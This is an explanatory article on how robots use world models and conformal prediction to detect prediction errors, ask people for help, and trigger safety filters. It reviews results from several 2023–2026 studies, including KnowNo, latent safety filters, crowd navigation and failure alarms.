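A robot that predicts its next camera image can check the prediction a fraction of a second later, in any building and without a human label, whereas a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The robot makes this prediction with a *world model*, which learns to predict what will happen next from the current observation and a proposed action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, divide a world model into three parts. An encoder compresses the observation into a list of numbers called the latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a decoder turns that prediction back into an image. Each part can fail outside its training data while the output still looks plausible, and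 an early error carries through to the later parts.

The distance between the predicted and the observed latent state can serve as the score. A large score shows that the model mispredicted the next state, but not that the robot was in danger. For example, a robot may mispredict how a curtain will move and still be safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that prediction quality affects safety only through a decision process.

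### Why a robot's own actions change its data

Robots can violate exchangeability even in a familiar room, because their actions determine what they observe next. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, isolated this effect with a fixed world model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm, each consisting of two video frames, an action and the frame that followed. To create a mismatch, they drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, where the model's errors were larger. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when both sets had the same mix of movements and 55.0% when the mixes differed most, although the model and the physics were unchanged.

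Likelihood-ratio weights raised coverage to 91.0%, and estimated weights raised it to 90.9%, although the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. Capping the weights at 5 left coverage at 83.8%. The test favoured reweighting because the calibration and test draws came from the same 192 transitions and the shift depended on a single measured feature. A new building would add transitions that the old data lack. Over several steps, the weights also have to account for the different situations the robot's earlier actions led to.

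People and other vehicles add a further complication because they react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers what happens when a robot starts using a newly calibrated safety margin. The people and vehicles around it change their behaviour, so the calibration data no longer describe them. The paper looks for a margin that is still valid once they have reacted to it. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, alternate between planning the robot's path and recalibrating on simulated people who react to that path.

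### KnowNo: asking when several plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) began the practice of asking for help at a conformal threshold, with a method called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible next steps and gives a probability of 0.44 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and less than 0.1 to each of the others. The calibrated cut-off is 0.21. Because these are confidences, the direction is reversed, and the robot keeps the steps above the cut-off. Two remain, so it asks which bowl to use.

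For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one calibration example and score it by its worst step. The steps within a task may depend on one another, as long as the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. A threshold loose enough to keep the right answer at the worst step also keeps it at every other step.

With 400 calibration scenarios, the method guarantees with 99% confidence that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. The guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly, the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, and each new combination of environment, instruction and goal comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. The table shows the results on real robots.

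| Task | Target | Correct plans without asking | Correct plans with KnowNo | Tasks completed with KnowNo | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

The planner met its target in both experiments, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans. A perfect selector would have needed help in about 25% of kitchen trials to raise correct plans from 62% to 87%, while KnowNo asked for help in 67%. Some of that difference was unavoidable, because many instructions were deliberately ambiguous and no score can show which bowl a person has in mind.

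The guarantee also counts a task as a success when a person made the choice. The robot chose alone in only 33% of kitchen trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among those trials, 39% of the choices the robot made alone were wrong. Ren and colleagues also replaced the language model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward certain answer letters. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%.

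These help rates apply to familiar conditions, because the guarantee and the tests both use scenarios from the calibration distribution. KnowNo's score measures uncertainty about an instruction but doesn't check whether the robot predicted the physical world correctly. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a confident language model would narrow the choices to one option, and the robot would act on it without asking for help.

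### Asking a question or requesting an intervention

A question is no help if the robot understands the request but can't do it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, presented a system at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference that separates the two problems:

1. The robot's policy, the program that turns images into movements, proposes ten movement sequences.
2. A world model predicts the images that each would produce, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words.
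3. Another vision-language model estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, and how likely it is that none does.
4. A conformal threshold with an 85% target, set from 80 calibration scenarios, decides which options remain.

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over by remote control and later trains on the correction.

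In one experiment, the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, the calibrated system succeeded 13 times, correctly asked for help 5 times and did the wrong thing twice. An uncalibrated system succeeded 10 times, did the wrong thing 8 times and asked for help unnecessarily twice. Selective risk was 13% (2 of 15) with calibration and 44% (8 of 18) without, though the samples are small.

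People intervened for 6% of time steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. EnsembleDAgger, the older method that Zhao and colleagues also used as a comparison, needed intervention for 16%. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. These figures count a question as a single time step, so they don't show how often the robot interrupts someone. The robot is meant to ask a question every time an instruction is ambiguous.

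Training on the corrections raised the success rate on ambiguous cup instructions from 65% to 80%. Yuan and colleagues then recalibrated, because the retrained policy moved differently and so produced different data.

None of these rates comes from an unfamiliar environment. Yuan and colleagues explain that the cup tests reused instructions from the calibration list, although the robot generated new movements for them. The system also relies on the world model's predictions being right. If the model predicts that the cup will land in the bin when it would fall on the floor, the later stages will approve the movement.

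### Does a large prediction error mean danger?

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. They set the threshold using other normal runs and tested two scores. The model's uncertainty flagged 95.1% of failed runs, and its prediction error flagged 87.5%. Both scores correctly passed about 88% of normal runs. The test set had only 7 normal runs and 9 failures.

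In one run, uncertainty rose sharply just before the robot dropped a cable. It had also risen during three aborted cable grabs, which were not failures but were rare in the training data. In a simulated task, Ward and colleagues counted a change in an object's colour and a loss of friction as anomalies, and the score rose for both. They warn that a harmless change in background colour could cause a false alarm. A robot that stopped at this threshold might therefore stop in any building with walls of a different colour.

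Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, tried to distinguish known failures from unfamiliar situations in a robot that reads gauges. They trained one world model on successful readings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge, and set a threshold for each. A video that neither model predicts well counts as unfamiliar. The system distinguished successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases with over 90% accuracy on videos from an office and an industrial site.

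The unfamiliar videos showed glare, shadows or blur. Ho and colleagues classed these as not safety-critical because the robot reports no reading in those conditions, whereas it can report a wrong one when a gauge is hidden. A large error under both models therefore indicated a harmless failure in this test, but only because the researchers had defined unfamiliar conditions as harmless. A new kind of dangerous misreading would also produce a large error under both models and would be labeled harmless too.

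### Widening the safety check when predictions fail

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) combines prediction error with a separate estimate of danger. The robot has a task policy for doing the job and a safety policy for retreating from hazards. A learned *safety value* estimates whether retreat is still possible from a latent state, and a value below zero means failure is unavoidable. Ordinarily, the task policy stays in control while the value of the next predicted state is above a small cut-off. But the robot learned the safety value from its world model's predictions, so errors in the model can make a dangerous state look safe.

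The method repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The encoder computes the current latent state, and the system measures its distance from the state that the model predicted. This distance is the score.
2. Adaptive conformal inference updates a threshold on the distances, with a 20% target and a step size of 0.05 in the main simulation.
3. The threshold, up to a fixed cap, becomes the radius of a ball around the next predicted state.
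4. The system searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is at or below the cut-off, the safety policy takes over.

A large prediction error enlarges the ball, but the safety policy takes over only if the ball then contains a state that looks dangerous. Far from any hazard, the robot can keep working even when it is badly wrong about the next moment. This is a better test of danger than a threshold on the error, but it still relies on the learned safety value. If the training data never included a hazard, the states near it may all look safe, however large the ball is.

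The cap on the ball's size comes from prediction errors on calibration runs (100 in the main simulation). The ball starts at this cap, so the robot is most cautious when it has just arrived. But if errors in an environment are larger than in nearly all calibration runs, the ball can't grow to match them.

The guarantee is weak over short runs. With the simulation's settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of T time steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, and it requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the safety policy's interventions can break this condition.

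In a simple driving simulation, the car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew and the safety policy steered away from an obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a different method, which treats a state as unsafe when several predictors disagree about it. In the slippery zone, the predictors made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed.

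The alternative was too cautious in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal created a mismatch by changing the length of the world model's time steps or delaying its images. The predictors then disagreed so often that the arm repeatedly retreated and stalled. This method had the fewest failures but left many tasks unfinished. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate under these shifts and far fewer failures than two other filters, but it also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions.

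In one run, the safety policy pulled the arm back from the vase, the safety value rose, and the task policy regained control. The robot then depended on the task policy to finish, but that policy had not been trained to resume after an interruption. Unfinished tasks are the study's closest measure of a stopping rate, but they don't show how often the safety policy took over or for how long.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were ten time steps old, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. In one of these runs, the error spiked when the tomato bounced in the dustpan, which was hard to predict but was not a failure. The tests replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't show whether a robot that chose its own actions would stall. The delays and sudden jerks were artificial changes to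 a familiar task, and the robot never moved to a new room.

### Giving people more room in unfamiliar crowds

A robot moving through a crowd can't just stop and wait for help, because people may walk into it. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore use uncertainty to change the robot's path. The robot predicts where each person will walk, then compares the prediction with where the person goes. The mixture of step sizes from Gibbs and Candès turns these errors into a radius around each predicted position. The policy receives the radii as inputs and is trained under a limit on how far the robot may intrude into the resulting circles.

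The policy was trained in a simulated crowd of 20 people and tested in three unfamiliar crowds. The table compares this policy with one that uses the same network without the radii or the limit.

| Crowd | Collisions, plain policy | Collisions, with radii and limit | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 7.3% | 2.9% | 36% |
| A fifth of people can move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 12.8% | 38% |
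| People follow a different walking rule | 4.3% | 1.0% | 47% |
| People walk in groups | 28.9% | 5.7% | 36% |

The full method ran out of time in at most 0.16% of unfamiliar trials, so it didn't avoid collisions by standing still. Most of the improvement with fast walkers came from the limit used in training. When the radii were inputs but training had no limit, the collision rate with fast walkers was 23.0%.

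Fast walkers were unfamiliar and dangerous. The circles around them grew, but collisions were still more than four times as common as in the training crowd, while average travel time rose by only about 4%. The different walking rule was unfamiliar but easier, and collisions fell for both policies. Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot without further training, but they did not measure how often a person has to intervene, which they leave to future work.

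### Failure alarms with new objects and lighting

Some tests put a real robot in changed scenes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied an alarm that uses a robot policy's internal signals to estimate whether the current attempt will fail. They set its threshold on familiar scenes, then tested it with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They also trained and calibrated a version on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions.

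Each version's F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The table gives the average scores over nine alarm thresholds for two robot policies.

| Alarm | F1, π0 | F1, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and calibrated on familiar scenes | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered scenes added | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The altered scenes helped both policies, but for π0 an alarm that always goes off still had a higher F1 score. F1 gives no credit for staying silent during a successful attempt, and the constant alarm's scores imply that about 58% of π0's attempts and 62% of π0-FAST's failed. An operator also can't tell from an average over nine thresholds how often the robot would stop at the one in use.
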